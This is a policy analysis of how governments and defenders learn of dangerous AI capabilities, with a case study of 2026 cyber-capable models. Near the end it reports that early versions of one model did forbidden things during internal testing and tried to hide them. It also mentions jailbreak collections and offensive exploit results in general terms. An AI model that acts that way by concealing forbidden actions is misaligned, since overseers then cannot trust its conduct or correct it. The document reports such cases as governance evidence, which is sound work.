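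O'Brien and colleagues list four places that could house the coordinator, without choosing one: the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the federal AI testing body, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and an office in the Department of Energy. The testing body seems the best place to start, because sorting reports requires an understanding of AI tests and companies may speak more freely to an office that can't fine them. CISA has better links with power companies, so it would be the natural choice to lead the cyber working group.

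Longpre and Appel (2025) make a similar proposal for flaws in AI systems in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They say that many researchers who find a flaw either don't report it or tell only one developer, although it affects several. They want a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone affected. Researchers who find a new capability could also fail to report it or tell only one developer. A researcher who gives one public model a new ability by writing better software around it may have found a way to give that ability to other companies' models too.

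### Responsible reporting

Kolt and colleagues start with the developers, and send different information to different recipients:

1. A developer sorts what it knows into three categories: how it builds and uses its models, what risks and harms they pose, and what it does to reduce them.
2. It sends all three categories to government. Other participating developers and approved independent experts get only the second and third.
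3. The experts advise on what the information means and what else developers should report.
4. Government and the developers choose a response, such as further tests, stronger safeguards or a new policy.

Only developers that share information receive it from others, which gives companies a reason to join. In the voluntary version, developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. Reports to other developers could leave out the company's name, although rivals might identify the company from the tests it ran.

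| | Coordinated disclosure | Responsible reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, evaluators, researchers, government testers and whistleblowers | Developers |
| What is compulsory | Developers' reports, if Congress passes a law | Nothing in the voluntary version; reports that a law specifies in the other |
| Who learns of a dangerous capability | The coordinator, then the defenders who need to know | Government, participating developers and approved experts |
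| How trade secrets stay safe | Reports leave out the model's design, training data and training methods | Government gets those details, but rivals and experts don't |
| Who chooses the response | The working group and the developer | Government and developers, with experts' advice |

For the substation finding, coordinated disclosure is the better first step because it reaches power companies and fewer people who don't need to know. Responsible reporting has the advantage of alerting other AI companies, one of which may be about to release a model with the same ability. The coordinator could get most of that benefit by asking those companies to test for the ability, without saying who found it first.

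To protect trade secrets, O'Brien and colleagues would leave some details out of coordinated disclosures, including the data and training tasks. An advance notice of a training run needs to describe both, so applying the same rule to everything a regulator receives would cause a problem. The regulator can keep advance notices in a separate system and send defenders only the finding.

### The costs of reporting

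A company can avoid reporting a dangerous capability by not looking for it. Kolt and colleagues' safe harbour, which would protect companies from legal liability for what they report, deals with only part of this problem. Suppose one company tests thoroughly, reports a finding and postpones its launch by two months, while a rival tests lightly and launches on time. The first company loses two months of sales even if nobody sues it.

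The law therefore has to require the tests as well as the report. Government testers should also examine some models whose developers have reported nothing, and O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to pay for that capacity. They also want penalties for companies that don't report or report inaccurately. The safe harbour should stop a regulator from using a promptly filed report against the company that sent it, but shouldn't excuse the company if its model later hurts people.

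Some finders also risk prosecution. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a tester who prompts a model into working out nuclear secrets might break US law by receiving them. Someone who makes a controlled substance to check a model's recipe might commit a crime too. The coordinator should be able to pass such checks to a government laboratory authorized to do them.

Leaks could help attackers or rivals, and they become more likely as more organisations receive the report. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and 39% with fifty. The coordinator can limit the damage by giving each recipient only what it needs. For example, the maker of a controller needs the details of the flaw, and a power company needs to know which controllers to disconnect, but neither needs to know how the model learned to attack them.

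O'Brien and colleagues suggest using existing rules to control who sees sensitive information. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of colour labels that show recipients how widely they may share something, and an exemption in US freedom of information law could keep rivals from obtaining a company's trade secrets.

A report can help a rival even if it doesn't reveal the method, because it shows that somebody has built the capability. A company unsure whether to spend $100 million on trying would be much surer after reading that another had succeeded. This is a good reason to keep the first report confidential, but it doesn't justify sending no report, because the developer's own launch would reveal the same thing later, when defenders had less time.

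Confidentiality also has drawbacks. It leaves out power companies that the coordinator didn't think of, and foreign ones that use the same controllers. It could let a government secretly turn the capability into a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States share findings with allies and give other countries credible signs that it won't weaponise them, though a secret programme would be hard to rule out. As soon as the coordinator receives a report, it should set a date for deciding whether to publish, and bring that date forward if the news leaks or a public model gains the capability.

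### What AI companies tell one another

AI companies already have a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", which are frontier AI capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, including some related to weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

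The definition is about harm rather than novelty, and the substation finding would fit it. But the developer could choose not to share the finding, and if it did share it, only members would hear about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

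Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as testing their own models or improving their safeguards. A member that heard about the substation model could check whether its own model had the same ability, but wouldn't be allowed to use the information to build a competing product. That limit would be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget that a capability is possible when they work on products.

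Outsiders know little about how companies have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It doesn't give the number of reports or an example of one company warning the others about a capability. The May brief credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements", but doesn't describe them. It is therefore unclear whether any company has used the agreement to report a capability, or how well that worked.

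In the best-documented use of the Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information to detect rivals that copy American models by training their own on those models' answers, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed its part in this. The work is relevant because copying can spread a dangerous capability. But copying also costs the companies a great deal of money, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate against it. They may not have such a strong reason to share an embarrassing test result.

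The Frontier Model Forum argues that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. That's reasonable for near misses and early suspicions. But if there is no duty to report a confirmed dangerous capability, five rival AI companies could know about the substation model while no power company did. Developers should therefore have to report any such finding, whether or not they have told their rivals. Sharing would then make no difference to their legal position.

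The Forum also warns that reports can be unreliable if companies must complete a full analysis by a short deadline. A company could instead send a short notice within 72 hours, saying what it had seen and how sure it was, and send the analysis a few weeks later.

Competition law limits what companies can agree on after sharing a finding. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former US officials doubt that AI companies need a special exemption to cooperate on safety. A 2014 government statement already supports exchanging technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on capabilities or release dates. Companies can therefore warn one another about a flaw with some confidence, but privately agreeing to delay their models would be riskier, so a request for delay should come from a public authority.

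Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body could be useful for agreeing on common tests, but power companies would still need someone to warn them when a model failed one.

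### Sorting real findings from false alarms

A coordinator will receive mistaken reports as well as real ones. O'Brien and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 reports a year and propose an annual budget of $8 million, three quarters of which would pay for 15 staff at $400,000 each. With 1,000 reports a year, each employee would handle about 67 and have little more than three working days for each. That is enough time to read and sort a report but not to repeat a difficult test, so the defending agencies would need their own testers.

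One test isn't enough to confirm a report. Suppose a coordinator receives 40 reports a year, of which 4 describe real, dangerous new capabilities. Its screening test catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the other 36. In an average year, the test flags 3.6 real capabilities and 3.6 mistaken reports. A flagged report is as likely to be wrong as right, because mistaken reports outnumber real ones by nine to one.

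Now suppose that the coordinator adds a second test, which is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Rule for flagging a report | Real capabilities flagged per year | False alarms per year | Real capabilities missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only test is positive | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Both tests are positive | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| At least one of two tests is positive | 3.96 | 6.84 | 0.04 |

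If the coordinator flags a report only when both tests are positive, nine in ten flagged reports are real, but it misses about 19 real capabilities every 25 years, compared with 10 under a single test. If it flags a report when either test is positive, it misses only one every 25 years, but nearly two thirds of flagged reports are false.

The two tests would disagree on about 7 reports a year, and only one in ten of those would be real. That is the same proportion as before any testing, so conflicting results don't help the coordinator judge whether a report is real. The coordinator needs to run a third test or look more closely at why the first two disagreed.

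The improvement depends on the second test being independent, which is another reason for outsiders to run it with fresh problems. If both tests count cheating as success, for example, they will be wrong about the same reports, so the second will add very little.

If the law defines a dangerous capability vaguely, companies may also report almost everything to avoid a fine. With 400 reports a year and the same 4 real capabilities, the first test would raise about 40 false alarms, and only one in twelve flagged reports would describe a real capability. O'Brien and colleagues point to a similar problem at the US hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material.

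They suggest standard forms, and electronic signatures so that reports from known experts go to the front of the queue. They would also adapt CISA's system for software flaws, which labels each flaw by what to do next, such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". The people using the labels would have to agree on what they mean. One person might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause 10 deaths, while another might use the word only for 1,000 or more.

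### Choosing a response

How much evidence the coordinator needs depends on the response. It can order another test after a single positive result, since that costs little and harms nobody if the result was wrong. Delaying a model used by millions of people should require more evidence. The table gives one reasonable way to match evidence to responses, using the substation model.

| Response | Evidence needed | What happens | Main cost |
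|---|---|---|---|
| Further tests | A credible report or one positive test | Government testers repeat the attack and check other companies' models | Testers' time |
| Early access for defenders | One positive test and a serious possible harm | Controller makers and power companies use the model to find and fix flaws | More people who could leak or misuse it |
| Restricted release | Two independent positive tests | The developer sells the model only to approved customers, or blocks work on industrial controllers for everyone else | Legitimate users lose a useful tool |
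| Delay | Two independent positive tests, and no milder measure that would work | The developer postpones release while power companies fix the most important controllers | Lost sales and benefits, while rivals catch up |

Further tests should include other models of similar size, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. If a public model has the same ability, there is little point in keeping the finding secret, and power companies need a warning that day.

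Defenders can often act on a warning before they have access to the model. For example, a power company can disconnect a controller from the internet without knowing anything about AI. Access then helps defenders fix the controller's flaws, because the model that can break into it may also be the fastest way to find them.

Somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, get access to the most capable models after a government review of up to 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order gives no public criteria for choosing those partners. A small rural power company may need help more than a large one but not know how to qualify.

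The same article criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres that take no money from the developers they would assess should provide outside checks, and that a federal standards agency should publish criteria for partners. The 30-day wait could also be a problem if an open model is only a few months behind, so the agencies should at least send warnings during that time.

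Restricted release can take several forms. In the hypothetical case of the virus-designing tool, the authorities ask the developer to limit access to people who are backed by an institution and have a reasonable purpose. The government could also require the tool to attach to every design a signed certificate stating what the user asked for. Companies that make DNA would check the certificate before filling an order. This would stop a careless criminal, but not one who found a supplier that didn't check.

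Delaying a model's release is the hardest response to justify, because it also withholds the model from people who would use it well. Delay makes most sense when the model's capability is far ahead of every other model's and defenders have something specific to finish. It should therefore have an end date and a goal, such as fixing the twenty most common controllers, so that the developer and the public can tell whether the delay is helping.

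These decisions are easier if people have made some of them in advance. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write a plan for each dangerous capability they can foresee, listing the people to call and the restrictions to apply. They also want developers to practise the plan with the agencies involved. If a capability could affect power companies, for example, the developer should have contacts there before it finds the capability.

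### When the evaluator misses its deadline

A test before release is useful only if the testers finish it. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would eventually require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If CAISI did not finish an evaluation in time, for instance because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

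In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) calls this the weak point of the design. The busier the evaluator was, the less the requirement would bind developers. Developers would still have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded, and could face liability for severe harm. Khan thinks these measures are enough for most purposes but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo.

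OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a deadline. Without one, an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model indefinitely, and a government could use the delay to punish a company it disliked. Khan instead proposes a time-limited extension, which keeps a deadline but doesn't allow a model's release just because the testers are busy.

Suppose CAISI has one team, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If three companies submit models on the same day, the team finishes the evaluations on days 30, 60 and 90. Under OpenAI's rule, the second and third companies could release their models on day 45, before the team had finished evaluating either. A single 30-day extension would move the deadline to day 75, long enough to finish the second evaluation but not the third. With three teams, CAISI would finish all three evaluations by day 30 and need no extension.

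Hiring those teams would be difficult. Khan estimates that a draft federal bill implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the main shortages to be expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more, and secure computers for classified work. She also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could run the evaluations itself rather than wait for a new industry of private assessors.

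Until CAISI has enough people, it could screen every model quickly and spend most of its time on those that seem to have a dangerous new capability. Only those models would qualify for an extension, and their developers would have to wait for the full test before releasing them. Other developers could release their models when the deadline passed.

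## How the new cyber capabilities of 2026 came to governments' notice

In 2026, two AI companies each judged a new model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to give everyone full access. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but withheld its strongest cyber functions. Governments learned of both models mainly because the companies had agreed to share their models or chose to disclose information.

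### What Anthropic knew before the announcement

Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February.

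Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. It isn't clear when Anthropic realised this. In April, when the company announced a programme to give defenders access, it said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic therefore probably knew about the ability by about 17 March, three weeks after internal use began and three weeks before the public heard.

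Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human steering, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, scored 67%. The difference in exploitation was larger. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) gives a figure of 181 for Mythos Preview.

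These figures compare the model only with its own predecessor, so they are good evidence of a jump at Anthropic but not of novelty.

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws was one of the main reasons for limiting access to it. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn a flaw into a complete attack. The company gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It monitored how they used the model but didn't block suspicious requests, since legitimate defenders make many of the same requests as attackers.

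Anthropic's safety policy didn't require any of this, as the company says in a footnote to the system card. Its discussion of the release decision under that policy covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. California can enforce a company's published framework, but that power is of little use when the framework doesn't require the precaution.

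### Which governments knew first

Some government testers had Mythos Preview before 7 April. Anthropic says it gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for cyber and other risks. The UK's AISI says it first tested the model before deployment. Anthropic also said on 7 April that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but it did not say when they began.

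In April, AISI confirmed that the model was better at hacking than earlier models. It succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model had been able to complete a year earlier, and was the first to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network. AISI had run the same attack on OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so its results provided the independent comparison that Anthropic's figures lacked.

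However, AISI had tested the weaker early version of the model, which failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. For about a month, the only published government result on industrial systems was a failure, while about 50 organisations had a version that could sometimes complete the attack. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what the best systems can do. An agreement to share models should therefore cover each substantially stronger version, including the one that customers get.

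### How governments reacted

The UK's public response was mostly advice. AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs, and the National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on using AI to find flaws. This response was sensible because AISI had shown only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

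Financial regulators had an interest because banks run on the kinds of software in which Anthropic had found flaws. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. A regulator responsible for other banks needed to know which of their systems were affected and when fixes would arrive. It couldn't learn this from the announcement, because Anthropic was rightly withholding details of unfixed flaws.

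In May, the debate in the United States was over whether the government should have access to a model for 90 days before release or for 14 days. The voluntary order of 2 June allowed up to 30 days. The table applies each period to Mythos Preview, assuming that the government received it on 24 February and that nobody else outside Anthropic could use it until the review ended.

| Length of review | Review ends | Delay for partners who would otherwise have started on 17 March |
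|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 March | None |
| 30 days | 26 March | 9 days |
| 90 days | 25 May | 69 days |

A 90-day review would have given officials plenty of time to understand the model, but would have kept it from the people fixing the flaws until late May. By then the public could use a rival model that was nearly as good on AISI's test. A 14-day review wouldn't have delayed the partners, but two weeks is short for testing a model whose abilities surprised its developer. The best compromise is probably to let vetted defenders use the model during a longer review, but the June order doesn't provide for that.

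The US government may then have intervened much more strongly. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that the government pulled Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June and that they returned in July with the government involved. If so, the government stopped a company from offering models in the same month that it issued a voluntary order on testing. One blog post is weak evidence for such an important claim, and the legal basis for such an action would need explaining.

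### How quickly the lead shrank

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing a source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies. On 30 April, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated company attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already available to anyone.

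A widely available system could therefore finish that test at least once within 23 days of the announcement, and within 65 days of Anthropic's staff first using the model. By mid-May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April result on it. But the newer version of Mythos Preview did better, and no other model had completed the industrial simulation.

Keeping Mythos Preview from the public still made some sense after April, since partners had a stronger version. GPT-5.5's safeguards may also have kept ordinary users from getting everything that AISI's testers could. But defenders outside the programme had much less time than the announcement suggested. Anthropic had promised to report what it learned within 90 days, by 6 July, and an attacker could already try a similar model by 30 April.

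### The sceptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* the day after the launch. He argued that Anthropic had given the model an easier task than a real attacker faces, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

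Anthropic's Firefox test was easier than attacking the full browser. According to the system card, it left out the sandbox, a layer of protection that limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. Almost every successful attempt also relied on the same two flaws, so Mythos Preview's high success rate didn't mean that it could exploit a wide variety of them. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could use four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The test therefore shows that Mythos Preview is better at exploiting flaws than the older models, but not that it can break into a fully protected browser.

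Some evidence also supports his point about open-weight models. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a startup, that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Finding a flaw in a huge program is harder than recognising it, and exploiting it is harder still. The claim weakens the case that Mythos Preview was uniquely good at spotting flaws, but it provides little evidence about whether other models could have turned them into attacks.

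In May, Marcus added in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, which combines many kinds of test. He based this on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Anthropic's own version of the index showed progress speeding up with Mythos, although the company admits that the size of the change depended heavily on the data and method.

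Marcus could be right about general ability and still be wrong about cyber skills. A model can be close to the trend across many subjects but well ahead of it in one, as Mythos Preview was on Epoch's separate index of cyber tests. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend substantially, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

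The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argues that AI had been finding software flaws for years, so Mythos's ability to do so wasn't new. He considers its gain of 16 percentage points on CyberGym solid but incremental. The type of task was old, but a rise from two working exploits in several hundred attempts to reliable exploitation can still count as a new capability. CyberGym also doesn't measure the skill that worried Anthropic most, because it tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw, which is far short of a complete attack.

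The sceptics' arguments would not justify ignoring Mythos Preview. If it had been exactly on trend, governments could have seen it coming and prepared. The sceptics have a stronger case against treating every company's announcement as an emergency. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one industry veteran's view that the real problem is fixing flaws rather than finding them. That would have been true with or without a leap in ability, and it suggests that governments should spend more on fixing flaws than on deciding exactly how new the model was.

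### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave the public an earlier warning. On 7 August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had convinced it that Astra had reached that level. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

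OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. In its safety overview that day, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The most advanced cyber features went only to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported. OpenAI also said it had worked to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own.

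This kind of release makes comparisons harder. Anyone who lists Astra as widely available has to specify which version they mean, because the public one lacks the functions that earned the Critical rating. Those functions could also be less unusual than the rating suggests. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations the same day OpenAI announced the rating.

It is unclear what OpenAI told governments before 7 August. Officials may well have known more than the public did, because OpenAI had a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the wider system for reviewing models wasn't ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the administration had briefed some companies on a review framework that week, 66 days after the June order. Companies still didn't know how to approach the government, how long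 a review would take or who would see their models. The framework also used terms such as "state of the art" without defining them.

The schedule would have been tight even with a working system. A 30-day review ending on 3 September would have had to start by 4 August, three days before OpenAI's public warning.

### Duty, agreement and choice

The table sorts the main disclosures by how they reached an authority, or should have.

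| What an authority could learn | When | Who could learn it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Mythos Preview can complete a simulated company attack | Before 7 April | AISI | Agreement |
| What Anthropic thought of the model's cyber abilities | By 7 April | US officials | Company's choice |
| Why Anthropic limited access | 7 April | Everyone | Company's choice |
| A newer Mythos Preview can also complete the industrial attack | By mid-May | AISI | Agreement |
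| Astra might be Critical | 7 August | Everyone | Company's choice |
| Astra is Critical | 1 September | Everyone | Company's choice |
| Astra's risks, tests and safeguards | By 3 September | Everyone, under California law; the European AI Office, under the EU's Code of Practice | Legal duty in California; in the EU, a commitment backed by the AI Act |

Legal duties may also have given California a little early notice of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic sent the state one of its regular summaries on 31 March, California could have learned about the model a week before the public, but only if Anthropic treated the cyber ability as a risk from internal use.

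California's duty to report incidents comes closest to applying, because of how early versions of the model behaved. Anthropic says that in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, they did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. These cases might count as critical safety incidents, depending on how serious they were and whether the tests were meant to bring out deception. Even if they did, the report would have been about the misbehaviour and might not have mentioned the model's skill at attacking software.

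### What an advance notice or a coordinator would have changed

An advance notice might not have predicted what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so the company could honestly have listed a lot of programming and no plan to build a model for cyberattacks. The computing figures wouldn't have helped much either, because Anthropic attributes the unusually large gain to specific advances by its human researchers. It keeps the details of those advances confidential.

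Two steps would have helped regulators. They could have asked how far the previous model got through a simulated attack, and learned that Opus 4.6 already completed half the steps on average. They could also have required an update as soon as training results exceeded the forecast. Anthropic saw enough to arrange its special review before 24 February, so an update could have reached officials at least six weeks before the announcement. The update would have described only a very capable model, so officials would still have had to ask about its cyber skills.

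A coordinator would have made more difference after Anthropic discovered the ability. If the company had recognised it on 17 March and reported it within 72 hours, the coordinator would have known by 20 March. Software makers, banks and power companies outside Anthropic's programme could then have had up to 41 days to prepare before AISI's GPT-5.5 result, instead of the 23 they got. They could have started finding staff and planning for a large number of urgent repairs without access to the model.

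The coordinator could also have asked OpenAI to run the same tests in March. It might then have learned that a second company was close behind, which Anthropic had no reliable way of knowing. Defenders could have planned for a lead of weeks rather than months.

Anthropic did much of a coordinator's work itself. It chose the partners, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and told the makers of affected software about the flaws. When it widened access later, it looked for organisations whose software, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is reasonable for a company, but it could miss a small utility whose failure would be a disaster for one region. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be best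 placed to do such work in the medium term.

A coordinator would have had 27 days between OpenAI's public warning about Astra and the start of its release. It could have asked what the model could do, compared the answer with what it knew about Mythos 5.1, and warned the makers of the software most at risk. Instead, companies were still waiting that week to learn how to contact the government.
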